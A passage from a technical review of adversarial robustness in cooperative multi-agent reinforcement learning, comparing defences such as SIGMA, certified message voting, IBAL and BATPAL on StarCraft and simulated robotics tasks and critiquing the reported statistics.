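With that weight, a single false reading that is 0.1 m too high shifts the estimate by only 0.02 m, but ten in a row shift it by 0.09 m. A filter therefore protects against brief faults better than against sustained attacks. It also needs *P*(*o* | *s*′), the fixed observation rule of a Dec-POMDP, and an adversary who adapts to the team does not follow a fixed rule.

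He et al. tested whether memory helps teams that trained against learned adversaries. They gave RMAAC policies the latest four observations instead of only the current one and left the other training settings unchanged. The table gives mean rewards over ten runs.

| Task | Four observations | One observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | −52.83 | −54.75 |
| Cooperative navigation | −208.19 | −210.41 |
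| Physical deception | 7.72 | 5.71 |
| Keep-away | −20.69 | −21.18 |
| Predator-prey | 7.10 | 6.12 |

The policies with four observations did better in all five tasks. Some gaps are small (about 1% in cooperative navigation), but they are probably real. Each gap is at least 2.8 times its standard error, based on the variances across runs that He and colleagues report.

Past observations may help agents cope with sensor noise and reason about what the adversaries are doing. They may also help simply because four successive positions show how fast and in which direction another agent is moving, which is useful even when every observation is accurate. Running the same comparison without perturbations would show how much of the gain comes from robustness. The largest relative gain was in physical deception, where agents have to mislead an opponent who is watching them. Recurrent networks, which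 can carry information over a whole episode, have had mixed results in larger tests.

### Estimating the state from the whole team

Recent methods learn the estimator instead of deriving it from known physics. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) first trains a model to infer the true state from each agent's history, using a simulator that provides that state. The agents then learn their policies from the inferred beliefs, without further access to the true state.

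A network that outputs a single best guess can go wrong when several states fit the observations. If the green robot disappears behind a pillar and could come out on either side, the network may guess the average of the two positions, which is inside the pillar. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and removes it in several steps, guided by the agent's own history or its teammates' observations, to produce one plausible state. Repeating the process can give a different plausible state, such as one with the green robot on the other side of the pillar.

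On most StarCraft maps, MAPPO agents won more battles with GlobeDiff than with three other estimation and communication methods, over three training runs per method. Yang and colleagues made the maps harder by hiding enemy types and health, after finding that reducing the agents' sight range from nine to three lowered MAPPO's win rate by only 0.03. On some maps, MAPPO did worse when given every agent's observations. Pooling observations similarly failed in Kilinc and Montana's task where the one agent that could see changed within episodes. The StarCraft tests hid information but did not include noisy or false observations.

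Li (2026) tested the team method *SIGMA* directly on noisy observations. At intervals, SIGMA sorts the agents into groups with similar observations. It encodes the observations in each group with a network and averages the results, so that errors specific to one agent partly cancel while the information the group shares remains. The groups then exchange information through an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight each group should give to the others. Each agent acts on its own history and its group's summary, so the agents have to exchange observations at run time.

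The experiments added independent Gaussian noise to every agent's observations on two StarCraft maps, one where five Marines fight six and one where eight fight nine. The baselines were QMIX and HYGMA, which also groups agents. The table gives win rates.

| Map and method | No noise | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6, QMIX | 79.87% | 35.64% | 40.00% | 11.87% |
| 5 against 6, HYGMA | 96.88% | 88.75% | 83.13% | 0.25% |
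| 5 against 6, SIGMA | 95.63% | 94.37% | 90.00% | 66.25% |
| 8 against 9, QMIX | 83.13% | 82.26% | 65.89% | 16.25% |
| 8 against 9, HYGMA | 98.45% | 88.12% | 77.50% | 23.75% |
| 8 against 9, SIGMA | 97.24% | 95.00% | 91.87% | 94.37% |

SIGMA did best at every noise level and lost little when observations were accurate. But its results at σ = 5 are almost implausibly good. The StarCraft test bed normally scales each feature to at most 1, so if Li kept that scaling, σ is five times the largest possible value. Averaging over all eight Marines would reduce the noise only to 5/√8 ≈ 1.8. Memory could reduce it further, although the units move and die during the battle. SIGMA also groups agents by the similarity of their noisy observations, so noise this strong should make the grouping close to random.

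One possible explanation is that the teams hardly use their observations. They trained under the noise, and blind teams do well on several StarCraft maps. Li doesn't report a blind team's win rate on these two maps, or how much win rates vary between training runs. They seem likely to vary somewhat, since SIGMA won more battles at σ = 5 than at σ = 2.5 on one map, and QMIX won more at σ = 2.5 than at σ = 1.5 on the other.

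Averaging across teammates, like averaging over time, removes less noise when errors are correlated. If each error has a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* errors has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), which never falls below σ√ρ. With ρ = 0.3, averaging over five agents reduces the error by only a third, compared with 55% if their errors were independent. Li acknowledges that correlated errors survive the averaging, and found that the effects of noise on agents' action scores were correlated within groups (0.31 and 0.35 on the two maps), even though the noise itself was independent. We can't infer from these correlations how much noise remains, because they compare only the sizes of the effects, and errors of similar size would still cancel if their directions were random. With real sensors, the noise itself can be correlated, for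 example when fog or jamming affects the whole team.

### When a teammate's message is false

Sharing observations gives each agent more information, but it also gives an attacker more ways to interfere. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out that an agent only misses information when a message is lost, but is misled when a message is manipulated. If the agent has a memory, the false message also affects how it interprets later ones.

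Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, measured the harm when an attacker altered messages to one agent at a time. The attacker knew the agents' networks and could change a message by at most 1 in the Euclidean norm. Some teams shared their full observations. Others used RIAL, an older method in which agents learn to send short messages, here one of four pairs of numbers. In the traffic tasks, up to 5 or 20 vehicles had to cross junctions without colliding. The table shows each team's result without an attack and its worst result across attacks that were active for roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters of the time.

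| Task and measure | Shared observations: no attack / worst | Short messages: no attack / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Large traffic junction, collisions | 0.14 / 22.0 | 0.16 / 0.67 |
| Small traffic junction, collisions | 0.01 / 1.64 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Predator-prey on a grid, prey caught out of 6 | 4.68 / 4.02 | 4.33 / 4.24 |
| Predator-prey with diagonal moves, prey caught out of 6 | 3.96 / 2.39 | 4.07 / 3.98 |
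| Navigation, agents at the goal out of 3 | 2.70 / 2.27 | 1.85 / 1.47 |

In the large traffic task, teams that shared observations and teams that sent short messages were equally safe without an attack. Under attack, vehicles that shared observations had up to 22 collisions, while those that sent short messages had fewer than one. The 22 collisions came from an older attack that Standen and colleagues used as a baseline, and their own attacks caused up to 18. But in navigation, teams that sent short messages did much worse than teams that shared observations when there was no attack, and the worst attack reduced both kinds of team's performance by about the same amount.

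The limit on the perturbation favours short messages, because each number in them is either 1 or −1. A change of 1 can move one number at most halfway to the other value, and rounding to the nearest valid message would undo any smaller change. An attacker who could replace the whole message would not face this limit. None of the teams had a defence, so the results show how exposed ordinary teams are but not how well a protected team would do.

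### A vote over subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, allow the attacker to replace messages completely but limit how many. Each agent in a team of *N* receives *N* − 1 messages, and the attacker may corrupt *C* of them, where *C* is fewer than half, or *C* < (*N* − 1)/2. With nine agents, the attacker may corrupt at most three of the eight messages each agent receives. With three agents, the attacker may corrupt none, so the defence cannot protect teams as small as Kilinc and Montana's.

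During training, each agent acts on a random subset of *k* messages. At run time, it runs the same policy on every subset of that size. If the actions are discrete, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, it takes the median of each component. This method protects against changes of any size to a few messages, whereas randomised smoothing, which also uses a vote, protects against small changes to the whole observation.

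Having fewer than half of the messages corrupted is not enough by itself. For discrete actions, the winning action also needs more votes than there are subsets containing a false message:

votes for the winner > (*N* − 1 choose *k*) − (*N* − 1 − *C* choose *k*).

With nine agents and *k* = 2, there are 28 pairs of messages. If two messages are false, 13 pairs contain at least one of them, so the winning action needs at least 14 votes to guarantee that one came from a pair of correct messages. The agent can check this condition at every step, but it may not hold, since correct messages can also lead to different actions.

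For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be free of false messages:

(*N* − 1 − *C* choose *k*) > ½ (*N* − 1 choose *k*).

In the example, 15 of the 28 pairs contain no false messages, which is just enough for the guarantee to hold. With three false messages, only 10 pairs contain none, so the guarantee fails even though three is fewer than half of eight. Setting *k* = 1 restores the guarantee, but the policy then bases each proposed action on only one message. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a larger *k* gave higher returns when no messages were false, but weaker protection against false ones.

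The guarantee is also limited. A discrete action is certain only to be one that some set of correct messages would have suggested, not necessarily the most popular one. The guaranteed return is therefore the worst that the policy could earn from random subsets of correct messages. A continuous action is certain only to lie within the range that correct messages suggest. Sun and colleagues give the safe example of driving at 45 mph when the messages suggest 40 or 50. But if half of the correct messages suggest passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the range includes driving straight into it. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's own observation is accurate.

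Sun and colleagues tested the defence with nine agents collecting food and ten managing stock, always with *k* = 2. With one or two false messages, the targeted agent earned about as much as it did without an attack. With three, which is more than the theory covers, it still did better than agents without the defence, which sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Training against learned adversaries, as RMAAC does, didn't help. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents trained this way could not adapt to arbitrary changes in several messages.

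Even using a single random pair of messages, without a vote, gave much better protection than using all of them. If two of eight messages are false, a random pair contains neither 54% of the time, while using all eight always includes both.

The vote relies on correct messages containing overlapping information, so that most of them lead to similar actions. But in Kilinc and Montana's tasks with one sighted agent, the messages are honest and most of them are wrong. In a nine-agent version, a badly sighted agent could form 28 pairs from the other eight agents' messages, and only 7 would include the sighted agent's observation.

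## Defences tested on attacks they were not trained for

Sun and colleagues' vote protects a team only against false messages. Most of the other defences described so far also target one kind of perturbation, and their designers tested them mainly on that kind. A deployed team may face a different kind, so several researchers have trained teams with different defences and tested them all against the same attacks.

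### Four single-agent defences in QMIX teams

In 2023, Guo and colleagues (not the group that built MARLSafe) made an early comparison of defences against attacks they were not trained for, using four small StarCraft maps. They trained QMIX teams with four defences taken from single-agent research: training against a one-step gradient attack, combining that attack with a penalty for changes of action, training against ATLA's learned adversary, and training against PAAD. Their version of PAAD uses a second QMIX network to pick the harmful action that each false observation is meant to cause.

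Each attack perturbed every agent at every time step, with a budget of 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on the other maps. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the four maps.

| Defence used in training | No attack | Gradient attack | ATLA attack | PAAD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98–100% | 0–5% | 0–90% | 0–2% |
| Gradient attack | 87–100% | 97–100% | 97–100% | 77–94% |
| Penalty | 34–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 77–95% |
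| ATLA | 53–100% | 0–3% | 2–100% | 0–13% |
| PAAD | 100% | 95–100% | 90–100% | 90–98% |

PAAD was the best defence overall, and training on the gradient attack came close to it except under PAAD's own attack. The two are similar, since PAAD also uses a gradient step to find its perturbations.

ATLA did badly as a defence. Under the gradient attack, its teams lost as often as undefended ones. On three of the four maps, undefended teams still won 74% to 90% of their battles against ATLA's learned adversary, although in theory a learned adversary should be the strongest attacker. Guo and colleagues point out that this adversary has to output a number for every feature of every agent's observation, whereas PAAD's network only has to pick actions. They also had trouble with exploding gradients and used a learning rate of 0.000001, so the adversary may have learned very little.

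Some teams did better under attack than without one. On 3m, where three Marines fight three others, the team trained with the penalty won 97% of its battles under the gradient attack and 34% with accurate observations. A team trained on swapped reports in the two-state game would also do worse when the reports were accurate.

### Hiding teammates from each other

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) presents a much larger comparison and a new defence, IBAL. Earlier attacks mostly use perturbations or actions that lower the estimated return. IBAL's attack is designed to stop agents from influencing each other, on the grounds that trained teams depend on coordination and rarely practise without it. This also avoids relying on QMIX's estimates of bad actions, which Lin and colleagues found to be poor.

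In each training episode, IBAL works as follows:

1. The program splits the team at random into two groups. The smaller has at most *K* agents, and never more than half the team.
2. At every time step, it sets to zero the numbers in each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group's actions.
3. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to what the larger group is doing.
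4. QMIX learns from the resulting episode in the usual way.

The attack measures influence with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the green robot is equally likely to brake or drive on, and blue's next observation always shows which it did, that observation carries one bit of information about green's action. If the program blanks out green, it carries none. The influence of group 2 on group 1 is

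*I*(*o*₁′; *a*₂ | *a*₁, τ) + *I*(*a*₁; *a*₂ | τ),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the groups' actions, *o*₁′ is what group 1 observes next, and τ is the team's history so far. The observation attack reduces the left-hand term and the action attack the right-hand one.

The program scores each number separately to choose which ones to hide. The proof that these scores bound the group's total assumes that learning an extra fact never increases mutual information, which is false in general. For example, knowing how one fair coin landed doesn't help you predict whether it matches a second one, unless you also know how the second landed. However, the paper checks the leftover term on the two smallest maps and finds it close to zero.

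On 8m, where eight Marines fight eight others, an agent cut off from its seven teammates loses 35 of the 80 numbers in its observation. The highest-scoring numbers turned out to be those that describe the teammates, so simply blanking out the other group would probably have worked as well. Hidden teammates probably look much like dead or distant ones to the agent.

In theory, the action term is always zero if τ includes every agent's history, because agents that decide separately make independent choices once those histories are known. But the program's estimates are above zero, probably because its model captures the history imperfectly and one group's actions still give clues about the situation. In the examples shown, the program selects retreats, in which a Marine backs away from the fight or a Medivac, a healing unit, flies off.

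The probability of replacing actions starts low and rises when the team wins at least 80% of the time. In tests it is 1/*K*. On the three smallest maps *K* is 1, so an agent chosen for this attack never carries out its own decisions. The attack therefore makes the team lose control of a unit, as well as hiding teammates. The paper doesn't report win rates under the observation attack alone.

### Nine teams under five attacks

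The comparison covers nine kinds of QMIX team on six StarCraft maps. They are IBAL, an undefended team, teams trained with random observation noise, random actions, a one-step gradient attack, ATLA or ERNIE, and two defences against attacks on actions, ROMANCE and WALL. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, which trains a team against an evolving set of varied attackers that can replace agents' actions a limited number of times. WALL is trained on the Wolfpack attack from *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which replaces one agent's action and then those of the teammates whose behaviour would change most in response.

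The figures below are averages of the published win rates on the six maps.

| Team trained on | No attack | Random noise and actions | Gradient (observations) | ROMANCE's attackers (actions) | Wolfpack (actions) | Interaction-breaking (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 97% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| Random observation noise | 97% | 80% | 87% | 73% | 55% | 5% |
| Random actions | 97% | 78% | 79% | 81% | 60% | 5% |
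| Gradient attack | 97% | 84% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% |
| ATLA | 97% | 81% | 91% | 68% | 63% | 11% |
| ERNIE | 97% | 81% | 85% | 72% | 55% | 7% |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 83% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 98% | 85% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 99% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

IBAL is the best defence in four columns, but training on the gradient attack protects best against that attack, and WALL protects best against Wolfpack.

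Defences against false observations carry over poorly to ROMANCE's attackers. Training on the gradient attack adds 3 points against them, and ATLA adds none. Protection carries over better in the opposite direction. WALL's agents saw no false observations in training but won 89% of battles under the gradient attack, more than ERNIE's agents or agents trained on random noise. The attack misleads one randomly chosen agent at each step, which looks to the rest of the team much like a teammate occasionally making a bad move.

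The gradient attack is also mild. At a budget of 0.1, undefended teams still won 58% of their battles on 2s3z. Under Guo and colleagues' gradient attack, which had half that budget but perturbed every agent, they won 5%. This difference in strength may help explain why ATLA's teams won 90% of battles on 2s3z under the 2026 gradient attack but 3% under the 2023 one.

It is also the only test in the table that perturbs observations alone. ATLA's own attack is missing, so the table has no learned adversary of the kind RMAAC and RMA3C were designed to resist.

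Blind teams do well on 2s3z and 1c3s5z, so the results on SMACv2, where agents have to use their observations, are more informative about false observations. Averaged over three SMACv2 scenarios, IBAL won 69% of battles without an attack and 56% under the gradient attack. Teams trained on the gradient attack won 53% without an attack and 56% under it. IBAL matched them under attack mainly because it played better without one. The paper has no SMACv2 results for ERNIE, ROMANCE or WALL.

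### Winning with one unit missing

In another test, a randomly chosen unit is disabled and stands still for the whole battle. IBAL won 80% of these battles on average over the six maps, compared with 40% for ROMANCE, the next best, and 25% for undefended teams.

Disabling one unit helps answer two questions left open by the early attacks on StarCraft teams. When Lin and colleagues misled one Stalker on 2s3z, the other four units may have been too weak to win. With one unit disabled on that map, undefended teams never won, but IBAL teams won 82% of the time. Four active units can therefore beat five, although the disabled one may still help by drawing enemy fire. MARLSafe's traitor experiment did not include a run with an idle traitor. On 8m, one idle Marine cut an undefended team's win rate from 93% to 13%, while IBAL teams still won 87% of the time. So much of the damage from a traitor may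 come from teammates who have never practised without its help.

IBAL's agents learned to reorganise. On the 8m map, a healthy Marine moved up to hold the front line when another became vulnerable. On a map with a Medivac, when the attack drove the Medivac away, wounded units walked to it and then returned to the fight.

The test somewhat favours IBAL because it resembles IBAL's training, in which agents regularly retreat and stop helping. The settings for *K* and for how many numbers to hide also come from experiments with one disabled unit on 2s3z and 8m, two of the maps used in the comparison.

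### Hedging between several possible adversaries

IBAL's agents get no indication of whether they are under attack. BATPAL, the method in Kazari and Dán's *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (2026), lets agents estimate what they are facing. It addresses compromised teammates more than false observations. An adversary takes over one agent's actions, and the other agents, whose observations remain accurate, don't know which agent is compromised or what the adversary's goal is.

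BATPAL sorts adversaries by how much they would hurt an ordinary team. If *V*max is that team's return without an adversary, *V*min its return with the worst one, and *V* its return with the adversary in question, the severity is

(*V*max − *V*) / (*V*max − *V*min).

If the team scores 100 normally and 20 with the worst adversary, an adversary that leaves it with 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. That puts it in the second mildest of four equal bands.

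During training, BATPAL learns the most harmful adversary it can find within each band's limits. A recurrent network learns to estimate, from an agent's history, the probabilities of which teammate is compromised, if any, and how severely. Each agent's policy receives these probabilities as an extra input. An agent that assigns 60% probability to no adversary and 40% to a severe one can then choose an action that works reasonably well in both cases, whereas a worst-case policy would act as though the severe one were present.

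Kazari and Dán also prove a limit on how far a policy designed for one band can fall short of the best possible response to any adversary in that band. The limit is smaller for milder bands. But the ordinary team already satisfies the same limit, because the bands are defined by how much that team loses, so the theorem doesn't show that BATPAL improves on having no defence.

The experimental evidence is stronger. BATPAL and the methods it is compared with all build on MAPPO. Like BATPAL, EIR-MAPPO estimates which teammate is compromised, but it always assumes the worst adversary. RAP trains against a population of adversaries, and Gen-Maxmin trains against one that attacks half of the time. The table gives win rates on 2s3z. Its last column is for teams trained against the adversary in question and told what they are facing.

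| Adversary | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Known adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| New, maximum damage | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| New, harder to detect | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| New, hardest to detect | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |
| From EIR-MAPPO's training | 38% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
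| From Gen-Maxmin's training | 50% | 15% | 64% | 47% | 8% | 69% |
| From RAP's training | 51% | 19% | 1% | 58% | 0% | 64% |

BATPAL is the most consistent defence here, and it does not reduce performance when there is no adversary. Kazari and Dán write that it almost always beats rival defences, even on the attacks those rivals were trained against, but in their results for four environments it does so in 7 of 12 cases.

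Removing the probabilities cut BATPAL's win rate against the new maximum-damage adversary from 72% to 33%. Training with the true type instead of an estimate lowered it almost as much, to 34%. A severity label doesn't describe how an unfamiliar adversary behaves, so agents that learn to trust the label completely have learned no other way to respond.

BATPAL could help the teammates of an agent with a faulty sensor, because to them that agent acts like a compromised one. It would not help the misled agent. BATPAL's estimates also depend on observations, so an attacker who falsifies the whole team's observations could make an uncompromised agent look compromised.

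### How firm the rankings are

New defences tend to do best in comparisons that include the attack they were designed for. In Lee and colleagues' 2025 tests, WALL had the highest average win rate under every attack, including ROMANCE's own attackers, against which it won 94% of games and ROMANCE won 88%. A year later, the same laboratory's interaction-breaking attack reduced WALL's win rate to 14%. IBAL's overall lead depends heavily on that attack. Across all six columns of the QMIX table, IBAL averages 91% and WALL 78%, but without the interaction-breaking column the averages are 92% and 91%. IBAL does train faster than WALL, taking 56 hours on average compared with 100. An undefended team took 47 hours.

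A one-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. On individual maps, the standard deviation across random seeds is mostly below 10 points but reaches 28. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports five seeds, but many of its figures look like averages over three. A win rate of 1.0% with a standard deviation of 1.80 appears several times. Three runs of 32 battles with one win in total would produce those numbers, but five runs of 32 battles cannot average 1.0%. Similarly, the SMACv2 figures fit two runs. With three runs per team and a standard deviation of 5 points, a gap of less than about 8 points on one map could easily be due to chance. The differences between 86% and 14% in the interaction-breaking column are far too large to be due to chance.

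The comparison also doesn't test each defence against an attacker trained to beat it. In both QMIX studies from this laboratory, the test attackers come from different random seeds than the training attackers, but neither paper reports training new attackers against each finished team. Only the gradient attack adapts automatically, because it uses the gradients of the network it is attacking.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest how much it can matter which policies an attacker was trained against. On 3m, under the ATLA attack, undefended teams won 81% of their battles, while teams trained with ATLA won 2%. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they trained a separate adversary for each team. If they reused the one from ATLA's training, it had trained against ATLA's agents and may have learned to exploit weaknesses that undefended agents don't share. An attacker trained against IBAL's finished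 policies could likewise reduce IBAL's win rates below those in the table.

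## What 82,620 test runs show about robustness

Most of the comparisons so far come from StarCraft battles and small particle worlds. Li and colleagues tested teams on 18 other tasks involving simulated robot hands, four-rotor drones, traffic and power networks. They trained teams without a defence, then measured how well the teams coped with 13 kinds of perturbation. They also examined how much robustness depends on routine training choices, such as the learning rate, which researchers usually tune for clean return alone.

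### 3,060 teams and 27 tests

Li and colleagues started from default settings and changed one setting at a time, which they say gave 34 training configurations. With 18 tasks and five random seeds, that makes 3,060 trained teams. Each team went through 27 tests: one without perturbations, 13 during a perturbation and 13 after a perturbation had stopped. Multiplying the two gives 82,620 test runs. Training and testing together took about 230,000 hours on RTX 4090 graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card. (It is unclear where the number 34 comes from. The options listed in the paper give 29 different configurations, or 69 if each algorithm's are counted separately.)

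The teams used MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for agents with different roles.

Six of the perturbations alter observations through noise, a gradient attack or a learned adversary, each applied to all agents with a budget of 0.1 or to one agent with a budget of 0.2. Another six replace agents' actions with those of a random, greedy or learned harmful policy, with a probability of 0.1 for every agent or 0.2 for one agent. (An appendix instead gives the learned policy a probability of 1 when it targets one agent, which would be a far stronger attack.) The last perturbation changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles. Li and colleagues sampled 50 variants of it and kept the worst result. Some variants change the reward, such as the penalty for a collision, so a team's score can fall even if its behavior stays the same.

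### How real the tasks are

Li and colleagues describe all four settings as real-world environments, but the tests ran in simulators.

| Setting | Tasks | What the agents control | Link to the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that push, stack, turn or throw objects | Modelled on a real robot hand |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Drones that fly to goals and avoid each other | Policies from this simulator have flown real drones |
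| Traffic | 3 | Lights in a 5×5 grid, or vehicles in a line | Synthetic road grid and simulated vehicles |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters in a power network | Real public data |

The hand tasks come from *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which built them in the Isaac Gym simulator. The quadrotor tasks have the strongest link to working robots. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trained policies in simulation and then flew them on real quadrotors, which held their positions and swapped goals.

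The traffic tasks have the weakest link to real traffic. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) introduced a synthetic grid of junctions and a model of 28 real junctions in Monaco. Li and colleagues left out Monaco because its agents have different kinds of observations and actions, so their only traffic-light task is the synthetic grid.

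The voltage tasks come from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Solar panels can push a network's voltage above its safe range, and the agents keep it within limits by adjusting the panels' inverters. The formal model of this task adds Gaussian error to the sensor readings, so even the "clean" test may contain some noise.

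### Two averages

Li and colleagues use a city's power grid to explain the difference between robustness and resilience. The grid constantly faces small disturbances, such as noisy sensors and changes in local demand, and a robust grid keeps working through them. An earthquake may cause a blackout that no control policy could prevent. Robustness is then how much of the supply survives the earthquake, and resilience is how well the grid returns to normal afterwards.

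Their formulas express both as returns:

robustness = average over *u* and *s*₀ of E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ | π, *u*, *s*₀]

resilience = average over *u* and *s*ᵤ of E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ | π, *s*ᵤ]

Here *u* is a perturbation drawn from the set of possible perturbations, *s*₀ is a normal starting state, and *s*ᵤ is the state the team is in after the perturbation. In the first formula, *u* stays active throughout the episode. In the second, the team continues from *s*ᵤ without further interference.

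The robustness formula averages over perturbations, whereas Han and colleagues' robust agent policy maximises the return under the worst one. The two criteria can rank teams differently. Suppose team A scores 100 under 12 of the 13 perturbations and zero under the last, while team B scores 85 under all of them. Team A has the better average, at 92, but an attacker who could choose the perturbation would reduce its score to zero. Some of the 13 perturbations are attempts to find the worst case, but averaging their results with those from milder ones hides how bad the worst result was.

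An average is reasonable for natural faults if the tests reflect how often each fault occurs. In this study, the weights depend instead on which tests were chosen. If each perturbation counts equally, observations and actions each make up six thirteenths of the robustness score and the environment one thirteenth. A team could therefore raise its score without coping any better with false observations.

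A high resilience score may reflect resistance more than recovery, because each team starts its recovery from the state it reached under the perturbation, and a team that resisted well has less to recover from. Starting every team from the same set of damaged states would separate recovery from resistance.

A return also combines how quickly a system recovers with how fully it recovers. Suppose one grid is dark for five hours and then supplies full power for five, while another supplies half power for all ten. Without discounting, they earn the same return, but only the first has recovered. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead defines resilience as returning to optimal actions within a set period and then continuing to act optimally for a minimum period. Under this definition, the first grid could be resilient, depending on the periods set,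 but the second could not.

Two quadrotor examples show that a team can have one property without the other. In the first, two drones flew to separate goals while a gradient attack altered their observations. They reached roughly the right places but drifted and could not hold their positions. Once the attack stopped, they reached their goals precisely, so they were resilient but not robust. In the second example, two drones shared a goal, and Li and colleagues added more and larger obstacles. The drones still reached the goal, with minor collisions. But when they started again from where that run had left them, now without the extra obstacles, one accelerated too fast and overshot, and neither settled. (The paper's appendix puts these examples under each other's headings.)

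In the second failure, the drones started closer to the goal than usual, so this was hardly a failure to recover from damage. The drones had trained on longer flights and had not learned to make a short one. Li and colleagues call this state aliasing, meaning that the policy treats two similar histories alike although they need different actions.

### Clean return as a guide

Teams with a high clean return also tended to do well under mild perturbations and to recover well from them. This link weakened almost linearly as the perturbations did more damage. The correlation between the amount of damage and the weakening of the link was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

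Under action perturbations, the trend for robustness was weak (0.37). It rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues removed MADDPG's results, a choice they seem to have made after seeing the data.

The correlation between clean and robust return inevitably weakens somewhat. If clean returns vary between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the damage from a perturbation varies independently of clean return with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 10/√(10² + 2²) = 0.98. It falls to 0.71 if the standard deviation of the damage is 10 points, and to 0.45 if it is 20. Better teams are no more fragile than worse ones in this example, so a weak correlation shows that clean return is a poor guide to which team will do best under perturbation, but not that improving clean return makes a team easier to attack.

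Badly trained teams probably explain part of the strong correlation under mild perturbations. The configurations include learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower than the default. A team that never learned its task scores poorly in every test, which raises all the correlations.

Among strong models, the one with the higher clean score can still be less robust. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models that each control a single robot from camera images and written instructions. Without perturbations, AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of attempts and CogACT in 94%. With perturbations, AVA-VLA succeeded in 50% and CogACT in 58%. The model with the lowest clean score also had the lowest score under perturbation.

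### From one kind of perturbation to another

Li and colleagues also correlated the teams' scores under each perturbation with their scores under every other. The correlations were lower between different kinds of perturbation (observation, action and environment) than within each kind, and were also lower between perturbations of one agent and perturbations of all agents. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise across kinds of perturbation or numbers of perturbed agents.

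That conclusion is stronger than the statistics support, because the tests show that some correlations are lower than others, not that they are zero. The tests also seem to count each pair of perturbations twice. Thirteen perturbations form 78 pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the first test imply 156 correlations, as if each pair were included in both orders. Counting each pair once would roughly halve *F*. For robustness, the difference between kinds of perturbation would still be significant, with *F* falling from 9.53 to about 4.8 (*p* ≈ 0.01).

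The difference between attacking one agent and attacking all of them might not remain statistically significant, because its *F* of 4.36 would fall to about 2.2 (*p* ≈ 0.14). This second test appears to use 144 correlations (12 × 12), which would include each perturbation's correlation with itself. These self-correlations always equal 1 and would exaggerate the difference.

The correlations also come from teams without a defence, so they cannot show whether a defence against one attack would help against another. Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods that protect against one kind of attack but not another. M3DDPG's agents can handle small changes in everyone's actions but not a large change in one agent's. EIR-MAPPO defends against compromised teammates but leaves teams vulnerable to false observations. In the StarCraft comparisons, however, training on attacks against actions gave good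 protection against a mild gradient attack on observations.

In a test on single robots, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, found that robustness to visual perturbations did not transfer to other kinds of perturbation. BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting regions out of camera images, improved performance by an average of 4.0% under visual perturbations and by 0.0% under the others. This is unsurprising, because editing an image cannot correct a motor that moves too far. A training method that changes the policy is more likely to help with several kinds of fault.

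### Why the algorithms differ

No algorithm was significantly more robust than the others overall. MAPPO and HAPPO did better under observation perturbations, and MADDPG did better under action perturbations.

Li and colleagues attribute the first result to MAPPO and HAPPO's centralised critic, which they say makes learning more efficient and more robust to noisy observations. But MADDPG has a centralised critic too. The algorithms also differ in how they update their policies and whether they reuse old data, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

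The explanation for MADDPG's advantage is more convincing. MADDPG's exploration noise continues throughout training, so its agents get used to actions that come out slightly wrong. MAPPO and HAPPO choose actions quite randomly at first, but their policies become nearly deterministic as they converge. If this is right, reducing MADDPG's noise should remove its advantage. Li and colleagues trained teams with a hundredth of the default noise, but report the effect only on overall robustness, not on robustness to action perturbations.

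### What the training choices do

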